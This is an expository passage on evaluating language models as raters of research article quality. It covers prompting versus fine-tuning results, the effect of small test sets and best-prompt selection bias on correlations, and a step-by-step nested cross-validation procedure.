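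Examples helped some models and not others. Fixed examples made GPT-4o mini worse. Llama's results were close to the 32.3% it would have got by answering "very good" every time, because it gave that rating to nearly all the articles that deserved it and to most of the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly shifted each model's default rating and did not teach it where the boundaries between levels lie.

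The benefit of fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the untrained models gave a single answer at a temperature of zero, so any slight leaning towards a higher or lower rating was lost. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o mini something new about quality, or it may have taught it to use all three ratings and so revealed differences it could already detect. Expected scores from the untrained model would help distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't include them.

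More data made little difference when Wu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different shares of the articles. On the harder task, accuracy rose only modestly between 20% of the articles (3,000) and 80% (12,000). On the easier task, most models were already above 68% accuracy with 20% of the articles (about 1,900). They used no fewer than about 1,900 articles on either task, so the results don't show how well training on 50 or 200 would work.

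The human ratings may be one limit on the model's accuracy. Every article in the harder task was good enough for an expert to recommend, and the difference between "very good" and "exceptional" rests on one person's opinion. Fine-tuning on such ratings will partly teach the model individual tastes, and training on more articles can't make those tastes predictable.

The balanced sample also differs from real use. In the full collection, 57% of the articles with one recommendation were "good" and 7% were "exceptional", so always answering "good" there would be right more often than the fine-tuned models were on the balanced set. A model trained on equal numbers of each rating would probably call far too many ordinary articles exceptional, unless the user corrected its probabilities for the true frequencies.

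Training has worked better on conference papers. Qin and colleagues trained a SciBERT model whose scores had the equivalent of a correlation of about 0.61 with average human ratings, which are steadier than a single expert's rating.

### Small test sets and lucky prompts

A small set of human scores is a weak test as well as a weak teacher. To find the margin of error of a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ papers, one can convert it to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

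$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.40 on 51 papers, $z$ is 0.42 and its standard error is 0.144. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.14 to 0.71, which converts back to correlations from 0.14 to 0.61. A judge with this result could be nearly useless or better than any prompted model in these studies. Langfeldt and colleagues used only slightly more articles, 58.

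Choosing the prompt with the highest correlation adds an upward bias. Suppose a user tries 58 prompts on the same 51 papers, and every prompt has a true correlation of 0.40. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 58 estimates would on average be about 2.3 standard errors above the true value. That gives a $z$ of about 0.76 and an apparent correlation of 0.64, even though all the prompts are equally good.

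The real inflation is smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same papers and their chance errors tend to go in the same direction. If the scores from different prompts correlate at 0.8, the best prompt would appear to have a correlation of about 0.53, which is still high enough to make an ordinary prompt look unusually good. Picking the best of several models, penalties or stopping points inflates results in the same way, even if nobody thinks of it as training.

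Setting half the papers aside for testing prevents the inflation but makes the estimated correlation very imprecise. On 25 papers, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69. Cross-validation makes better use of a small set because it uses each paper in turn for testing.

### Training and testing on the same few hundred papers

With fewer than about 50 human scores, it is usually better to keep them all for testing and use expected or averaged scores without any training. With a few hundred, a regression on a handful of outputs is a reasonable first attempt. The following procedure, called nested cross-validation, keeps every choice away from the papers that test it:

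1. Split the set by paper, so that all the runs, prompts and versions for one paper stay together. Otherwise the model may be tested on a paper it has already seen. If the reference scores are departmental averages, keep each department together too.
2. Divide the papers into five parts with a similar mix of scores. Deal out the rarest scores first, so that five 1* papers go to five different parts. If there are fewer than five, treat 1* and 2* as one group when dividing.
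3. Hold out one part and make every choice using the other four, including the prompt, the inputs, the penalty and when to stop training. Compare the options by splitting these four parts again.
4. Fit the chosen version to all four parts and use it once to score the held-out part. Repeat until each part has been held out.
5. Calculate the rank correlation within each held-out part and average the five results. Pooling the predictions first can mislead, because they come from five differently fitted models whose levels may differ.
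6. On the same held-out papers, compare the error with that of a constant answer fitted to the training papers, and compare the ranking with that of zero-shot expected scores. If token probabilities are unavailable, use averages of repeated zero-shot answers. Training is worthwhile only if it beats the zero-shot ranking by more than chance would explain.
7. Repeat the fitting with a quarter and then half of the training papers. If the results are still improving at the full size, more human scores may help. If they have levelled off, better scores, such as a second opinion on each paper, may be worth more than additional papers.
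8. Before using the judge elsewhere, test it on papers from another field or a later year without refitting anything. Cross-validation can't detect a judge that has learned one panel's preferences, because the same preferences are present in every part.
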